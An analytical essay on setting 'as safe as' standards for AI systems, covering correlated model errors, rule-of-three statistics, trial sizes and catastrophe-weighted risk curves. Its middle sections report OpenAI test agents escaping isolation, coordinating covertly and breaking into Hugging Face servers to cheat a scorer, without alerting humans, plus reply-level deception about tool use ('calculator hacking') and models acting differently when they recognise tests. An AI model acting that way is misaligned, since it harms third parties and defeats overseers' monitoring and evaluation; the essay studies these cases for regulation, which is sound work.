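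*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. The average was about the same without the questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging three forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 reduces random error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts would. For three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, the equivalent is 2.1 independent forecasts.

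The gap between models and people may be smaller than these figures suggest. When something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, so some correlation is unavoidable. The human figures also come from earlier research, not the same 568 questions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but a newer test on a different subject also found correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. If each question had three wrong answers and the models picked among them at random, two failing models would agree only a third of the time.

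The researchers also had 15 models vote on the answer to each question. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, which was worse than the best single model (90.5%). If the models' errors had been independent and each model had been right 80% of the time, a majority would have been right on more than 99% of the questions.

Better models may share more of their remaining mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looks only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, so that two good models don't seem correlated just because they are usually right. On these questions, two models chose the same wrong answer substantially more often if they were both accurate, or if they had the same developer or underlying design. This may be partly because some wrong answers are nearly right, and good models tend to choose those.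 A more accurate model could therefore make fewer errors in total but share a larger proportion of them with other models.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how often the researcher expects independent models to agree. Suppose half the questions are hard, and two models never fail on easy questions but fail independently on 20% of hard ones. Each model is wrong 10% of the time, so a researcher who ignored difficulty would expect both to fail on 1% of the questions. They both fail on 2%, even though they share no fault. For a regulator, the more useful baseline is the group of people the models would replace. If those people find the same questions hard, replacing them with models adds less correlated risk than the 1% baseline suggests.

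A shared system can still be the better choice, because the error rate matters as well as the correlation between errors. If two employers use independent algorithms that each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, 1% of good applicants lose both jobs. A shared algorithm that wrongly rejects 1% shuts out just as many from both jobs, but wrongly rejects none of the others. However, according to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that society can lose when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is better than every alternative each user has. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether sharing one algorithm makes it more likely that the same people will lose out everywhere.

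Developers might also be able to make models that fail differently without making them less accurate. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases.

### Speed, attackers and unfamiliar errors

The health-advice agent answers about 1,140 users an hour. If its operator takes six hours to notice a dangerous fault and switch the agent off, about 6,800 people will have used it by then. A nurse who had misunderstood a guideline might advise thirty callers before the end of a shift. Comparing errors per call would miss this difference, because the harm also depends on how long people take to intervene.

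Past error rates are a poor guide to how often a system will fail under attack. Suppose an agent mishandles one email in 10,000. In normal use this would seldom matter, but a criminal who discovered what caused the error could send the same email to every copy of the agent. Human clerks would react differently to the same email, and one might warn the others. An attacker can also keep trying. Even at Astra's refusal rate of 91.5%, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 59% of the time, unless another safeguard stopped the attacker first.

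Unfamiliar errors are a problem because people design their checks around human mistakes. A pharmacist looks for a misplaced decimal point, but may not expect a fluent, detailed summary of a patient's history to describe the wrong patient. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe using AI agents to study over a thousand very long records of other agents' work. The analysing agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying without questioning it. The investigators believed a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysing agents' errors. But people could not have read so much material in the time available, so an investigation using only human researchers would have been much smaller.

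### The break-in at Hugging Face

The records came from OpenAI's July 2026 tests of hacking ability, during which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on separate tasks and intended to keep them isolated. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Mowshowitz notes that these were a small fraction of the agents under test, most of which never found the message board.

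OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events over a weekend, but no evidence that the agents tampered with the company's public models and datasets. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. A week later, OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

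The motive seems to have been to cheat on the test. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, though OpenAI had not intended this. They had worked out how to produce the right answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. It classified 97 as expressing an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 in helping other agents, but the investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully. The scorer did not actually check for cheating, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

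The agents failed together for several reasons. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same research model, and many had the same kind of problem. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The agents also influenced one another. When one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. The share then rose to over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board. If each of the 533 had joined independently with a 20% chance, about 107 would have joined, give or take 9, but 480 or more did. Testing one agent at a time would miss this kind of failure, because an agent that behaves well alone may behave differently after reading messages from hundreds of others.

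### What the break-in can be compared with

The agents' attack can be compared to one by a gang of hackers, but OpenAI warns that companies should no longer assume an attack will be limited by how much human attackers can pay attention to and coordinate. A closer comparison is with several hundred professional security testers who abandon a difficult exam to break into another company's computers. In a group that large, someone would very likely tell the examiner. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to join, but none tried to alert a human.

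Human testers would have had reasons for restraint that the agents lacked. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of US congressman Ted Lieu, states that the same act by a human would be a felony. A tester could also lose their career, a risk an agent doesn't face because its run ends when its task does. Some agents on the message board gave up the chance to complete their own tasks so that others could learn from the result.

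Earlier AI systems don't offer a close comparison either. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra writes that typical cases of cheating six months earlier involved a single agent changing a test or opening an answer file. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien consider two more serious precedents. In a Chinese espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025, Claude carried out most of the operations, but under human direction. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, escaped from an isolated test environment, but a simulated user had told it to, and it did not go on to attack another organisation.

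Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the groups of agents as "civilizations". Some critics objected to human comparisons altogether, saying that this one distracted people from OpenAI's responsibility for its poor security and monitoring. Fortune's writer accepted the point about responsibility but thought the metaphor helped non-experts understand the attack. The critics have the better case when it comes to setting a safety standard, because a regulator can require a company to monitor its agents but can't use "safer than a civilization" as a criterion.

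### Comparing consequences instead of causes

A defender of totals can reply that victims care about what happens to them, not about what kind of mistake caused it. A patient who dies from an agent's bizarre error is no worse off than one who dies from a tired nurse's ordinary error. If the agent prevents 35 deaths a year, a regulator who rejects it because its errors are strange lets 35 people die each year.

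This is a strong argument when the record includes all the important consequences and the future is likely to resemble the past. The Hugging Face incident meets neither condition. It killed nobody and exposed limited data, so it would add very little to the total harm. But its cause suggests that a larger group of more capable agents could do much more damage. Causes matter even to someone who cares only about consequences, because knowing the causes helps predict what will happen next.

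### A separate comparison for each class of failure

The regulator could instead divide failures into classes and require the new system to be at least as safe in each one. French railway inspectors already do this for individual and collective accidents, despite the word "globally" in GAMAB. Consider an invented hospital that wants an agent to take over its clerks' work with patient records:

| Class of failure | Clerks, incidents a year | Agent, incidents a year |
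|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes, such as sending a record to the wrong ward | 200 | 80 |
| Disclosures to an outsider using a trick | 5 | 15 |
| Misuse without any outside influence | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 206 | 96 |

The agent has fewer than half as many incidents in total, but outsiders trick it three times as often. If the hospital compared each kind of failure separately, it would have to fix that weakness before using the agent, perhaps by letting a clerk handle all requests from outside. It could leave the weakness in place if it compared only the totals.

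The result depends on who draws up the classes. A company could hide a weakness in a broad class, and an opponent could divide failures so finely that every system would fail somewhere. Even an agent exactly as safe as the clerks in each of ten separate classes would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking at least as safe in all ten (0.5<sup>10</sup>). The regulator should therefore choose a few important classes before seeing the results and allow a margin for error in each.

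Some classes of failure, such as the health-advice agent's faulty update, will have no counterpart in the old system. Their old rate is zero, and no test could show that an agent matches it, so the regulator would need to set a fixed limit or require every reasonable precaution.

Better records would also help regulators classify failures by cause. After the break-in, METR called for companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would look for the agent's apparent motive and how its training and working conditions had produced it. An agent that cheats on a harmless task and one that attacks another company could then belong to the same class if both were trying to fool a scorer.

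### Comparing the whole arrangement

The regulator could also compare complete arrangements of people, AI and safeguards, as the Swedish screening trial did. It could then judge an agent to be as trustworthy as the person the agent replaces, even if the agent needs much stricter controls.

OpenAI uses similar reasoning about the break-in. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. In a later test, running a model with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses for customers reduced its tendency to compromise computer systems more than 100-fold in some cases. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often a customer's agent would do the same.

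The incident is better evidence about OpenAI's testing arrangements, which included people as well as models. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in the same test, and staff decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They took it offline and made some repairs, but testing resumed two days later. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

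A complete arrangement also offers less protection if its parts share weaknesses, as when copies of the health-advice agent check one another's advice. Wijk and colleagues faced a version of this problem because they analysed the incident with GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but could not rule them out.

### Restricting the system to comparable uses

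An operator can avoid some doubtful comparisons by giving the system a narrower job. The health-advice agent could answer questions about minor illnesses, for which the telephone service has a long record, and pass everything else to a nurse. The hospital could require a clerk to approve any change suggested by its records agent that affects more than 50 patients. That would limit the harm a fault could do before anyone noticed it, but it would make the work somewhat slower.

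Such restrictions work only if the system stays within them. OpenAI had restricted its agents to isolated tests, but they got out. For a capable agent, the regulator would need evidence of how well the restrictions hold, as well as how the agent performs within them.

### Which reference points survive

The five differences do not affect every reference point equally:

| Difference | Comparison that becomes unreliable | What a regulator could use instead |
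|---|---|---|
| Copies fail together | Average totals, including the average individual risk in MEM | A separate limit on large failures, or ALARP applied to shared faults |
| Speed | Errors per decision | Harm per year or per incident |
| Attackers | Past records of people or older systems | Both systems' results under equally determined attacks |
| Unfamiliar errors | Scores on exams designed for people | Harm in actual use, or a similar AI system's record |
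| Missing deterrents | People's rates of misconduct | The whole arrangement, or fixed limits on what the agent can access |

All five differences cause fewer problems for ALARP than for most comparisons, because ALARP doesn't require an older system that failed in the same way. An operator can ask whether releasing an update to 1% of users first is worth the cost without knowing how often nurses make mistakes, but someone still has to estimate how much harm the precaution would prevent.

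A competitor's model also tends to fail in ways similar to the model being assessed, since two language models are more alike than a model and a nurse. This similarity doesn't make it a good standard of safety, because both models may be prone to the same mass failure, and comparing them would then show no difference.

### What would show that totals are enough

Total failure counts would be a good enough guide if systems with fewer failures overall also had fewer in every serious class. Researchers could test this by ranking many AI systems by their ordinary error rates, then separately by how often attackers trick them, how often they exceed their authority and how often they fail at the same tasks as other systems. If the rankings largely agreed, a regulator could rely on totals for most decisions. The finding that more accurate models share more of their mistakes is a reason to doubt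 that the rankings would agree.

Operators could also check whether errors come in clusters. The health-advice agent has about 27,400 contacts a day. If 1% of them led to a minor error, and the errors were independent, the daily count would average 274 with a standard deviation of about 16. A standard deviation of 160 would show that many of the errors had a common cause, or that the error rate changed from day to day, for instance because users asked harder questions on some days. The operator could then look for the cause before it produced a serious failure. A standard deviation close to 16 would suggest that few of the errors had a common cause, but it would be little evidence about a fault that appears once in a thousand years.

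## Whether the comparison can be measured

A regulator who requires an AI system to be "as safe as" something else needs to know how often each fails. Serious failures are rare, and the rarer they are, the more a system has to run before its record gives a useful estimate of their rate.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate still possible is the one for which:

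(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is why the hospital's agent had to handle three million requests without misusing any to show that it matched clerks who misuse one in a million.

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Waymo has since driven almost that far, but a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

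Other claims take much more driving:

| What the tester wants to show, with 95% confidence | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row assumes 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the test detects a real improvement. For a 5% reduction in deaths, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

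The rule of three requires three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure to confirm aviation's limit of one in a billion hours. That would take 1,000 airliners about 340 years of continuous flight. A million copies of an AI agent could accumulate the same hours in about four months, but they wouldn't confirm that the agent meets the limit, because the rule requires independent trials and copies of one model share their faults. If a fault appears only on a certain date, for example, running a million copies before that date provides no evidence about it.

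A contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers objects in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage. Engineers take many precautions when they build a car, so they have some confidence in it before it drives, and the miles add to that. In the simplest model of this kind, engineers who began 90% confident that their cars matched human drivers would need only about 64 million clean miles to become 95% confident. This approach is more realistic, but the result depends on whether the engineers' initial confidence was justified.

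### A trial of the health-advice agent

Suppose a regulator randomly assigns callers to the health-advice agent or the telephone service. Ordinary errors by the agent cause 6 deaths per million contacts (*p*<sub>1</sub>), and the telephone service causes 10 (*p*<sub>2</sub>). For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of contacts in each arm of the trial is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × (*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>) ÷ (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 7.8 million

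With 10 million contacts a year split evenly between the two services, the trial would last about 19 months. By then the regulator could expect about 47 deaths in one arm and 78 in the other.

The operator would almost certainly learn nothing from the trial about the faulty update that could kill 5,000 people. The update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing each year, which gives it about a 1 in 640 chance of appearing during those 19 months. The operator would need 3,000 years without a faulty update to confirm that rate.

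### The margin in "no worse than"

No trial can prove that two rates are exactly equal. A regulator testing whether a system is "as safe as" another therefore has to choose a non-inferiority margin, like the 20% in the Swedish mammography trial. Kalra and Paddock suggest that such a test might take fewer miles if people accepted cars that could be slightly worse than human drivers but were probably better.

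The saving depends on how good the new system really is. The table assumes the same power and significance level as the health-advice trial.

| Claim to be shown | True deaths per million contacts, agent and telephone | Contacts in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is better | 6 and 10 | 7.8 million |
| The agent is worse by less than 2 per million | 6 and 10 | 3.5 million |
| The agent is worse by less than 2 per million | 10 and 10 | 39 million |
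| The agent is worse by less than 5 per million | 10 and 10 | 6.3 million |

If an agent only matches the telephone service, showing that it meets the narrower margin would take a trial of 78 million people. The wider margin makes the trial feasible, but allows up to 50 extra deaths a year among 10 million users.

Choosing the margin therefore means deciding how much harm to accept. In drug trials, the company usually proposes a margin and the regulator reviews it. An AI developer has reason to prefer a wide margin because it makes the test cheaper and easier to pass. The regulator should at least approve the margin before anyone sees the data.

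### What counts as one trial

As with numerical limits, the choice of unit can decide the result of a test. Besides users and hours, a tester could count a general-purpose model's tasks or its tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes). Counting mistakes per token makes a long-winded model look safer than a concise one that makes the same mistakes. If the tester counts errors per hour, a fast agent looks more dangerous than a slow one that makes as many errors on the same work.

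The unit of measurement also affects how large a problem seems. Researchers at OpenAI found "calculator hacking" in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 (0.035%). In these replies, the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. If replies were independent, this would occur in about 0.7% of 20-reply conversations.

A large number of trials also doesn't help if most of them are easy. A hospital that knows an agent has corrected a million essays still knows almost nothing about whether the agent will misuse patient records. For agents, it may be better to count actions that could do harm, such as payments, prescriptions or changes to a patient's file. Testers would then need a separate count for each kind of action, and some kinds would be too rare to provide much data.

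### Short-lived models and poor human records

Developers may replace a model long before a trial of it ends. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) covers four OpenAI models released over about eight months. At that pace, the 19-month trial of the health-advice agent would outlast about nine models. The operator could combine their data only by assuming that the models were equally safe, which is part of what the trial was meant to test.

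Even one model's record may cover several different systems. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next. This may be partly because OpenAI adjusted the models' instructions after release.

Human performance is often less well documented than the AI system's. Kalra and Paddock warn that the human driving record is incomplete and keeps changing, with American road deaths falling from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Nurses' mistakes are harder to count than crashes, because there may be no record linking a caller's death to the bad advice they received. If the telephone service caused 100 deaths but its managers discovered only 50, the agent would look more dangerous than the service it improves on, because its complete log would show all 60 deaths from its ordinary errors. Organisations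 without good records of human error can use indirect measures like MARIA's.

### Models that recognise a test

Measuring a model's behaviour also assumes that it behaves the same way in tests and in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family.

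OpenAI's tests were even easier to recognise. When Williams and Sheahan's team asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it correctly labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the standard tests as tests, and mislabelled only 5.38% of real conversations as tests. Exam-style questions and similar cues made the tests recognisable. In tests for scheming, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real use.

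Models that can recognise a test when asked don't necessarily think about it unprompted or act on it, and the evidence about their behaviour is mixed:

- Models that mention being tested tend to refuse more harmful requests, which inflates their safety scores, according to research cited in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026).
- When Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress such thoughts, the model misbehaved more in some tests, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts.
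- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did.
- The kind of test may matter. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its ability than as a test of its limits.

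Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model may behave worse when it believes nothing real is at stake. At least one outside evaluator has declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

Tests could provide much less evidence if the agent recognises them. Suppose an agent passes 3,000 tests without a failure. The rule of three puts an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate. If the agent recognised 90% of the tests and always behaved well in those, only the other 300 provided evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the limit rises to 1 in 100. If it recognised 99%, the limit is about 1 in 10.

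### Near misses and incident reports

Testers can look for milder failures that happen more often. American drivers injure about 70 people for every one they kill, which is why the injury comparison takes millions of miles instead of hundreds of millions. But using injuries to predict deaths assumes the ratio is the same for machines. An agent might make few small mistakes, but a larger proportion of its mistakes might be fatal.

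Near misses, such as a dangerous prescription that a pharmacist stops, have the same weakness, and companies rarely document them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop where 22 experts discussed this and other gaps in the evidence. Participants pointed to NASA's reporting system for aviation, which exists because airlines hesitated to share information directly with their regulator. A similar neutral body could collect near misses from AI companies.

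Incident reports are better at revealing new kinds of failure than at showing that a system is safe. Companies may publicise successes and keep quiet about failures. Reports often lack detail about which AI system was involved and what it contributed, and databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI helped to find or exploit them. A regulator also can't turn a count of incidents into a rate without knowing how much people used the system.

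### Simulating a release

Williams and Sheahan's team tried to predict misbehaviour before release without using tests the model could recognise. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the team compared these predictions with what happened.

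The new model classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. In the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12. Predictions based on prompts that OpenAI had chosen because they had caused trouble before were correct in 7.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation's predicted rates were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, which it predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, when the true rate was about 21 times as high. The team attributes most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and has since fixed some of those differences.

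The method suits comparisons with a predecessor, because both models can answer the same conversations. It doesn't measure deaths or other final harm. By the rule of three, a simulation of a million conversations with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 3 in a million. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in it.

Outsiders can make less accurate predictions using public conversations. Predictions from an old public collection were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's recent data. A regulator could use the public collection to roughly check a developer's figures without access to private conversations.

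### Expert judgement and risk models

When nobody can observe enough failures, analysts can estimate a risk in parts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk model as a scenario leading from a hazard to a harm, with estimates of how likely each step is and how much damage would follow. The earlier calculation of biological attacks per year was a very small model of this kind. Scores on capability tests are among the inputs to such models.

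Experts often have to supply the other inputs. According to Jackson and colleagues, few people know both a field, such as biological weapons, and how AI is changing it. Good general forecasters might help, and some researchers have used language models as simulated experts. Simulated experts are inexpensive, but using them is potentially circular because the models would be estimating the danger of models like themselves.

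Combining the estimates is also hard. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If all five depend on the same skill, it succeeds up to 50% of the time. Most current risk models treat the steps as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Analysts could estimate how strongly each pair of steps is related, but that takes ten estimates for five steps and 45 for ten steps.

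A deeper problem, according to Jackson and colleagues, is that the AI catastrophes these models describe have not happened, so analysts can't test the models against past events the way insurers test flood models. Analysts can still test parts of a model, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers in a randomised experiment, and they can vary each input to see which ones change the answer. Neither check shows that the total is right, and the total is often too low because it leaves out scenarios that nobody modelled. An underestimate can still help a company decide which danger to tackle first, but it's a poor basis for declaring a system below a safety limit.

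Pre-AI baselines will become harder to measure too. As criminals come to use AI routinely, there will be fewer recent records of what they can do without it. Eventually, researchers may have to recruit people and deny half of them access to AI.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating risks in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because exact figures would be misleading. The health-advice agent causes fewer deaths than the telephone service if the yearly chance of the faulty update is below 1 in 125. A band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would therefore settle the comparison, but one that extended to 1 in 100 would not.

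### The least demanding reference points

Rules based on good practice need the least measurement. Without knowing anyone's failure rate, an inspector can check that an operator releases each update to 1% of users first. For frontier AI, though, somebody still has to find out which precautions work.

Capability thresholds require evidence about what a model can do, which is easier to obtain than a rate of harm. A single success can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but showing that it lacks one is harder. If a model fails all 30 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be about 10%, and an attacker may try thousands of times.

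ALARP requires an estimate of what each precaution achieves, but not always an exact one. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can give very different estimates of total damage and still rank the same precautions in the same order. An operator can use that ranking to decide which precautions to take first, but still needs figures for costs and benefits to decide when to stop adding them.

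Comparisons with a predecessor are manageable when both systems can do the same tasks and the differences between them are small. A competitor's system is harder to compare because its developer holds much of the data. Comparisons with humans require failure rates for both the system and people, and the human rate is often badly recorded. MEM and other numerical limits don't require a human failure rate, but the strictest of them require more evidence about the new system than any trial could provide.

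Touzet and colleagues looked at five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that regulators in all of them combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for unacceptable events. A health regulator could likewise use a trial to compare the agent's ordinary errors with the telephone service's, and require staged updates whatever the result.

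## Whether catastrophes can be compared with ordinary risks

A health regulator that requires staged updates still has to decide how to count the deaths a faulty update could cause. The health-advice agent's average of 65 deaths a year includes 5 deaths to account for a 1 in 1,000 chance of 5,000 deaths. Counting them this way assumes that 5,000 people dying in one week is no worse than 5 people dying every year for a thousand years.

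### Frequency against number killed

Engineers often plot large accidents on an *FN curve*, which shows the yearly frequency *F* of accidents that kill at least *N* people. The agent's ordinary errors kill one person at a time, about 60 times a year, so its curve starts at about 60. From *N* = 2 to *N* = 5,000 the curve is flat at 0.001, the yearly chance of the faulty update, and then it drops to zero.

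A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph:

*F* ≤ *C* ÷ *N*<sup>*α*</sup>

*C* sets the height of the line and *α* its steepness. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, calls a line with *α* = 1 risk neutral, because an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. With *α* = 2, it must be a hundred times as rare.

HSE sets a limit at one point on the graph. It considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that the danger was just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium,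 so applying it to AI is only an analogy.

The Dutch line for industrial sites has *C* = 1 in 1,000 and *α* = 2. For accidents that kill 50 or more people, it allows a yearly chance of 1 in 2.5 million, which is 500 times stricter than the British limit.

| Test | Limit | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average deaths, compared with the telephone service | 100 a year | 65 a year | Passes |
| British limit for 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year | Fails |
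| British limit extended to 5,000 deaths with *α* = 1 | 1 in 500,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year | Fails |
| Dutch line at 5,000 deaths | 1 in 25 billion a year | 1 in 1,000 a year | Fails |

The agent therefore fails every test for large accidents, although replacing the telephone service with it would save an average of 35 lives a year. Releasing updates to 1% of users first would reduce the deaths from a faulty update to about 50, which would still break the British limit. On the extended British line, a 1 in 1,000 chance is tolerable only for accidents that kill up to 10 people, so the operator would have to start with 0.2% of users.

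Neither country has enforced its limit strictly. HSE estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the limit. Its policy for such sites, set out in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk, though it encourages operators to take affordable measures voluntarily. The Dutch line was a guide value that local authorities could exceed if they justified it, according to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing from Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, a network of Dutch safety experts.

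In 2024 the Netherlands replaced this use of the curve with "attention areas", the areas around a hazardous site where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors (Post, 2023, *Modernisering omgevingsveiligheid*). An evaluation had found that the curve didn't match how officials and residents thought about danger, and that planners were discussing safety too late. Planners now ask early on how far an accident could reach. The operator of the health-advice agent could similarly ask how many users a faulty update would reach before somebody stopped it. That number is easier to measure and control than the chance of a fault.

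### One large accident or many small ones

The steep Dutch line is based on the assumption that 1,000 deaths in one explosion are worse than 1,000 deaths in separate road accidents. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) found more evidence against the common belief that the public agrees than for it. They define catastrophe aversion as preferring, between two risks with the same average number of deaths, the one whose death toll varies less. Of the 19 survey results they list, 13 point towards accepting catastrophes, three point towards aversion, and three are mixed.

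The survey answers are weak evidence about what a regulator should do. The choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. The wording also had a large effect. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people chose between two responses to a disease that was expected to kill 600. One would certainly leave 400 dead, while the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of people when the question described the outcomes as lives saved, but by only 22% when it described them as deaths.

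There are also moral reasons to prefer that people share the same fate. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four choosing among four aircraft, one of which has a hidden defect. Each person has a 1 in 4 chance of boarding the defective plane whether or not they travel together, but if they fly together, nobody is likely to be left grieving for the others. Rheinberger and Treich show that avoiding catastrophes can also conflict with fairness. If a coin toss decides which of two people dies, there can never be two deaths, but the two people have unequal outcomes. Their outcomes would be equal if the toss decided whether both lived or both died.

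These arguments are less convincing for disasters that damage the society around the victims. A hospital system that could treat 5,000 patients over many years might collapse if they all arrived in a week. In simulations by Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic, reported in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, sudden mass deaths reduced population size over time more than the same number of deaths spread out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a certainty of 200 deaths with a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths, about two-thirds of the American population when he wrote. The expected number of deaths is 200 in both cases, but he would deal with the second danger first because he considers losing most of a country more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

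A regulator who accepts this can give extra weight to deaths in large accidents. If each death from the faulty update counts as *w* ordinary deaths, the agent's weighted total is 60 + 5*w*, which is below 100 as long as *w* is less than 8. Squaring the number killed in each accident, one of the methods that Rheinberger and Treich discuss, gives *w* = 5,000 and a total of 25,060, so the agent fails. The regulator therefore only needs to decide whether *w* is above or below 8.

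Dutch flood engineers have proposed another method, which adds three standard deviations to the average number of deaths. The agent would score 65 + 3 × 158, or about 540, and the telephone service 100 + 3 × 10 = 130. The agent fails because its yearly total is so unpredictable.

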